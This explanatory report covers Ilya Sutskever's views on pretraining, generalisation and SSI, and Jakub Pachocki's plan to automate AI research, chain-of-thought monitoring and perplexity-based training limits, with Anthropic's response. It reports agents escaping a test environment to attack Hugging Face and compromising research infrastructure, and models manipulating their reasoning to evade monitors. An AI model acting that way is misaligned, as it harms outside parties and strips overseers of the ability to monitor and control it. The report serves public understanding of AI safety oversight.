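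Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported on 26 August that SSI could be days away from a launch. Citing unnamed experts, it described a model that would supposedly keep learning after release by changing its parameters as it read. An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed once it is in use, and it holds a user's document only in temporary memory, which is lost when the conversation ends. No launch had been reported by early December 2026.

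### The end of pretraining "as we know it"

Sutskever's best-known talk since leaving OpenAI was at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in December 2024. He was accepting an award for the sequence-to-sequence paper of ten years before. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that pretraining "as we know it" would "unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing through better chips and larger clusters, but the supply of human text does not, because "we have but one internet".

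A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to their experiments in 2022 makes the problem clearer:

loss ≈ E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that remains however good the model is, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants. If a developer runs out of new text, D stops growing. Making the model larger then shrinks only the middle term, and the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^b.

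How soon this matters depends on how firm the limit on data is. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. But Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that a model can train on the same text about four times with almost as much benefit as from new text. Developers can also filter their data better or use models to generate more of it. Sutskever named synthetic data as one possible successor to pretraining, along with AI agents and giving models more computation when they answer. By the time he spoke to Patel, he thought Google might have found a way to get more out of pretraining. His claim was only about pretraining, and developers had already started to add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

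### Why models learn worse than people

In the Patel interview, Sutskever also discussed how little models learn from their data. He called it "super obvious" that they "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests yet failed at simple things. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

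He blamed this partly on reinforcement learning. Developers must choose what to train on, and he suspected that many choose tasks that resemble the public tests without quite intending to. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so.

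A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about ten hours. One explanation is that people are born with much of the necessary ability because of evolution. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concluded that people may "have just better machine learning, period".

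He thought part of the difference was a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution and learns nothing until it receives a score at the end. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever suggested that emotions serve this purpose in people, and recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions to brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. However, Sutskever thought a value function would only make training more efficient, since anything it achieves could be done more slowly without one. He had ideas about the deeper principle but declined to discuss them.

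His evolutionary argument is incomplete, because although mathematics and programming may be new, people do them with much older abilities, such as planning, spatial reasoning and language, which evolution may have shaped. Patel also suggested a more practical approach, training models on a much wider range of tasks. A company pays for that training once and can then run as many copies of the model as it likes, so slow learning may not stop the model from being very useful. Models have also improved a great deal since the interview, especially at programming, so the two-bug story is weaker evidence now. The gap in learning speed could still persist, because more training can improve a model's results without making it learn faster.

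### The age of research

Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into an age of research, roughly from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, roughly from 2020 to 2025. Scaling appealed to companies because they knew that more data and compute would give them a better model, whereas research might give them nothing. As a result, he said, everyone did the same thing. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he considered the field to be back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

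Sutskever argued that testing a new idea does not require the largest computer. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the field embraced the transformer only as researchers confirmed its value at increasing scales, and asked how SSI would distinguish a comparable advance from an idea that fails at larger scales. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised. Sutskever said that the gap was narrower because rivals divide their compute among many projects and spend much of their money on serving customers.

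The Nvidia deal supports both of them to some extent. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. The technology site i-SCOOP sees no contradiction between the deal and the interview, since an idea comes first and compute then brings it to the frontier. But the deal also means that SSI's ideas now face the large-scale test Patel asked about.

Many people took the interview to mean that scaling was over. Three days later, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) calls this walking back his comments. That description is partly fair, because he had told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", though he had immediately added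 that they would continue to improve. The clarified claim is easier to defend but harder to test, because he has not said publicly what result would show that the missing thing had been found.

Asked when a system would learn as well as a person and then become superhuman, Sutskever said in 5 to 20 years, or roughly between 2030 and 2045, but he gave no calculation. In a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025, he argued that such a system is possible because the brain is a biological computer, so a digital one should be able to do the same things. *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes his prediction that AI would one day do "all the things that we can do". Even if his argument is right, it doesn't show when this would happen or whether today's methods could achieve it.

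Patel raised the possibility that it might happen sooner if a company ran a million copies of an AI as good at research as Sutskever. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. But a company could train its copies differently, and Sutskever suggested that competition between agents might push them towards different approaches.

### AI that cares about sentient life

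Sutskever told Patel that companies should aim for an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought such an AI might be easier to build than one that cares only about people, because the AI would be sentient itself. He said people understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, because that is the most efficient way. He believes that empathy, including some for animals, arises from this. An AI might come to care about other minds in the same way.

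Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them. An AI that cared equally about all sentient beings might give human interests very little weight. Sutskever agreed that his might not be the best criterion and said he mainly wanted companies to have a short list of ideas to consider. He also assumed that AI will be sentient, and gave no more evidence for this than he had for his "slightly conscious" tweet in 2022. Human empathy for animals is also a discouraging precedent, because most people who feel it still eat animals.

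He also worried that a powerful enough system might pursue even a sensible goal so single-mindedly that people would dislike the results. He said it would help to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, perhaps by agreement, though he didn't know how. A year later, his former colleagues Altman and Brockman proposed something similar. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase. Sutskever had predicted to Patel that fierce competitors would start working together on safety as AI became visibly more powerful. The proposal fits that prediction, although it is only a call for an agreement.

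For the longer term, Sutskever considered giving everyone a personal AI to earn money and look after their political interests. He feared that people would just read its reports and stop taking part. He saw connecting brains directly to AI as the answer, because people would then understand what it understands, but he said he did not like this solution.

Sutskever's technical and safety arguments both concern generalisation. He suggested that alignment may be hard because an AI's grasp of human values is fragile and breaks down in situations unlike its training. If so, a method that made models generalise as reliably as people would improve both their abilities and their alignment, which helps explain why SSI treats the two as one problem. But an AI that generalises well could pursue a bad goal just as reliably, so someone would still have to give it the right goal.

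### Showing AI to the public

By November 2025, Sutskever was less sure about the straight shot. When asked whether it was still the plan, he said "Maybe." He thought SSI might change course if superintelligence turned out to be far off. Over the previous year, he had also come to put more weight on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance".

He reasoned that people, including most who build AI, cannot imagine systems much more powerful than the ones they use. He said that an essay about such a system does little to change that, but seeing one at work does. He expected companies to become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI felt powerful to them, and governments and the public to want to act. This is consistent with his earlier view that OpenAI need not share its science, since he wanted people to see what AI can do, not necessarily to learn how it works.

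Patel also argued for gradual release on the grounds that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the question was what to release first. He imagined something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and quick but without much knowledge, which would learn on the job to be a programmer or a doctor.

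That changes the plan more than he acknowledged. If a system does much of its learning after release, SSI cannot finish checking it beforehand, because the system will keep changing. Having customers would also bring back some of the pressures SSI set out to avoid, such as running costs and comparison with rivals. Officially, the plan has not changed, and the Nvidia announcement eight months after the interview still described SSI as a straight-shot laboratory with one product.

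### What outsiders can check

SSI has published no research. Apart from its short mission statement, most public information about it comes from press releases and Sutskever's interviews. i-SCOOP says that insulating a lab from commercial pressure also insulates it from public scrutiny, and notes that there are no model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks), no reports from outside testers who tried to make a model misbehave, and no independent evaluations.

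Some of this is normal for a company that has released nothing, since developers usually publish model cards when they release a model. Outsiders can judge the reasoning behind the strategy and read the safety research that Sutskever co-authored at OpenAI. But they don't know how SSI measures safety or capabilities, so they can't tell whether one is ahead of the other. They also don't know how much of its computing power goes to safety work, which was at least a subject of public dispute at OpenAI.

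According to FutureSearch, Sutskever has left open the possibility of publishing safety research while keeping the rest private. FutureSearch estimates a 42% chance that SSI will have released nothing to the public by the end of 2028.

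## Pachocki and the plan to automate AI research

Jakub Pachocki came to AI from theoretical computer science. As a student at the University of Warsaw he was one of the world's best competitive programmers, and in 2012 he won Google's Code Jam contest. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on faster algorithms for optimisation problems. After joining OpenAI in 2017, he led work on OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against copies of itself and beat the world champions in 2019. He later led the development of GPT-4.

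Pachocki recalled in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that around 2017, OpenAI's researchers saw that adding compute steadily improved results in game-playing, robotics and text prediction. The company then sought far more compute than it had planned and concentrated its research on a few methods that could make use of it.

By mid-2023 Pachocki was working on RLSlow, a project that used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. These models work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The first results convinced him and his colleague Szymon Sidor that the method would scale. Pachocki wrote that they spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

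Altman named Pachocki chief scientist on 14 May 2024, the day Sutskever announced his departure. OpenAI had promoted Pachocki the previous October, and he then resigned and returned during the week of Altman's firing. Altman wrote that Pachocki had run many of the company's most important projects.

### Two dates

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman and Pachocki said OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Pachocki described the second as a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. He also thought superintelligence might be less than a decade away. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", but he thought disclosing the plan was in the public interest.

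The 2023 Superalignment plan had also called for an automated researcher, but one that would work on alignment. The new targets cover AI research in general, including research that makes models more capable. They are steps towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems.

### The first target

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, "according to our measurements", it had an AI intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

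By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, writing code and running programs, and an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

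The first figure measures only how long agents run. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours uses 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays, even if all four fail. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took the figure to mean three days of research output for each day of human work. OpenAI cautioned that research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such figures. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but available compute had grown too.

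The success rates, which are more informative, rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, according to an AI classifier that judged the tasks whose outcomes it could determine. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because an intern can need help. The definition is easy to satisfy, since it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help a person may give. It also includes tasks that take a few days, whereas the intervention figure covers only tasks that take a day or less. OpenAI set and defined the target, and judged whether the company had met it, using internal data that nobody else can check.

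The interventions and the small share of planning matter more for the 2028 target, because that system is supposed to run larger projects with much less direction.

### Alignment as a problem of generalisation

Pachocki published "An Alien Mind" and called for the industry to slow down on the same day OpenAI announced its intern, as *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) notes. Pachocki wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that he feared no one was prepared.

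Pachocki considers AI "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and get a system whose overall behaviour they cannot fully explain. He separates goal alignment, whether an AI tries to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, whether it acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. Value alignment concerns him more in the long run. As models become more capable, they work in situations less like their training, and developers cannot be sure that the values they taught will carry over.

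He describes two ways of teaching those values. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually by having another AI judge the model against written principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. As an example, he cites an incident in the summer of 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but did other things that violated the spirit of what they had learned.

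The other way is to build on pretraining, for example by adding texts that encourage aligned behaviour. The danger is that later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves those objectives.

Pachocki thinks that checking a model's behaviour is arguably even more important than the training methods, because nobody has a theory that predicts how a model will generalise. OpenAI has done this mainly by monitoring the chain of thought. Developers score the model's final result but not its reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of it. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to train the reasoning itself, but also to stop competitors from training their models on it.

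Pachocki now trusts this tool less, for several reasons. Models' reasoning increasingly overlaps with their messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also lets them do more without writing down steps that a monitor could read. He hopes to repair the method and combine it with monitors that examine a network's internal activity. Even so, he expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

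### Pursuing RSI while asking for a slowdown

Pachocki gives a competitive reason for steering OpenAI towards RSI: "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He also wants automated researchers to work on alignment. He argues for training smarter models quickly because people will need them to defend against dangerous AI, for instance by securing computer systems before attackers can break in.

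But he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. In the longer term, he wanted companies' own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

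Kahn called the case for RSI circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that when a company says it must be fastest and everyone should slow down, only the first half can take effect. It also objects to using an automated researcher nobody understands to solve the problem that nobody understands AI. The commentary is not neutral, since it favors China keeping up its pace.

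Pachocki had anticipated the first objection, writing that his reasons for pursuing RSI did not imply that greatly accelerating research was "the right collective action". He favoured combining slowdowns with a greater focus on alignment. A company can consistently prefer that everyone slow down while refusing to fall behind if they don't, just as a country can arm itself while seeking a disarmament treaty. But every competitor can reason the same way, and then nobody slows down. Pachocki promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but he did not specify in the essay what would trigger that.

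Pachocki has a weaker answer to the objection about using AI to align AI. He points out that the most useful alignment methods so far, such as human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring, came out of general AI progress. Both examples are sound, but he says chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable. Like the Superalignment plan, his plan depends on people being able to trust the automated researcher.

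OpenAI's conduct that summer gives some idea of what a voluntary slowdown involves. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Other work continued. Until 6 August, most of its large experiments on GPT-6 Astra (its next model) and similar models tested the new protections.

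On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. But researchers offset about 85% of that reduction by giving more to other models, so the restrictions delayed work on Astra-class models while hardly reducing the total. OpenAI concluded that researchers will move compute to other uses when controls block the original one, which is a problem for any attempt to slow the field by restricting one kind of training.

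### A score for pretraining

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a common yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published OpenAI's own results on it. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for a model's loss on held-out text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a test text of T tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that has read "I really like". If the next word is "chocolate", only the probability it gave to "chocolate" counts.

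If a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4 to three successive correct tokens, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, and their average would be 1.00. A perfect model would give each correct token a probability of 1, so its average would be zero.

Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists most of the scores below, and the one for GPT-4o and o1 comes from Anthropic's reply. The last column converts each score into a probability. A model that gave every correct token that probability would get the same score.

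| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki does not know what abilities will appear in the next range, and warns that developers may not be testing for them.

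The score barely moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

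That rate rests on less than a year of data. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop. If the drop is real, the long flat stretch fits Sutskever's 2024 prediction about the end of pretraining better than the 2026 data does. The chart doesn't show whether the recent gains came from bigger computers or better methods. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute, which would help answer that.

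### Common limits

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that none of them will cross until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. In the passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki asks for a first limit and a concrete condition for going beyond it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow. The limits would provide a trigger for slowing down, which was part of what "An Alien Mind" lacked, though he did not say what score should set the first one.

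He argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly when models get better at prediction, whether people or AI systems do the research. A limit on loss would therefore still apply if AI systems took over most of the work. His worries about monitoring are another reason to limit loss. Loss measures a model before it has learned to reason in writing, and better pretraining is one of the things that let models do more without written reasoning.

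Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose 2020 study had shown how smoothly loss falls with scale, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and published Anthropic's loss curve. Each company tests its models on its own code and in its own units, so their scores are not comparable. Kaplan said that only the shapes of the curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

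Part of the difficulty, Davidmanheim explains, is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. If a model gives a whole word a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. If another model splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, the total loss is still 1.39, but the average per token is 0.69. The second model looks twice as good even though it predicted the word no better. Companies could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would still need to test on the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

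Kaplan's other objections would apply even with a shared test. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability they score 127 and 142.5. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he added that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a cap on loss would stop the weaker model first. He also thought that companies could easily evade a cap by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable.

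He worried most that companies would do more reinforcement learning if they couldn't improve pretraining, and he considers that possibly the more dangerous path. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI's experience in August lends some support to his worry that effort would shift, since its researchers quickly moved compute to whatever the new rules still allowed.

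The history of reasoning models fits poorly with Pachocki's argument that surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction. His own project, RLSlow, led to one of the largest jumps in ability of recent years while the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed. Kaplan also wants to track the abilities of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for these. The two men agree that limits are needed and disagree mainly about how much those limits should depend on loss.

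They also differ on who should do the checking. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published their own essay in favour of limits. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI had earlier dated its reinforcement learning pause to July and August, so this may have been a second pause. The Rupture Brief found that neither of OpenAI's November essays mentioned an outside verifier, although Pachocki had suggested third-party auditors in September. Kaplan proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies.
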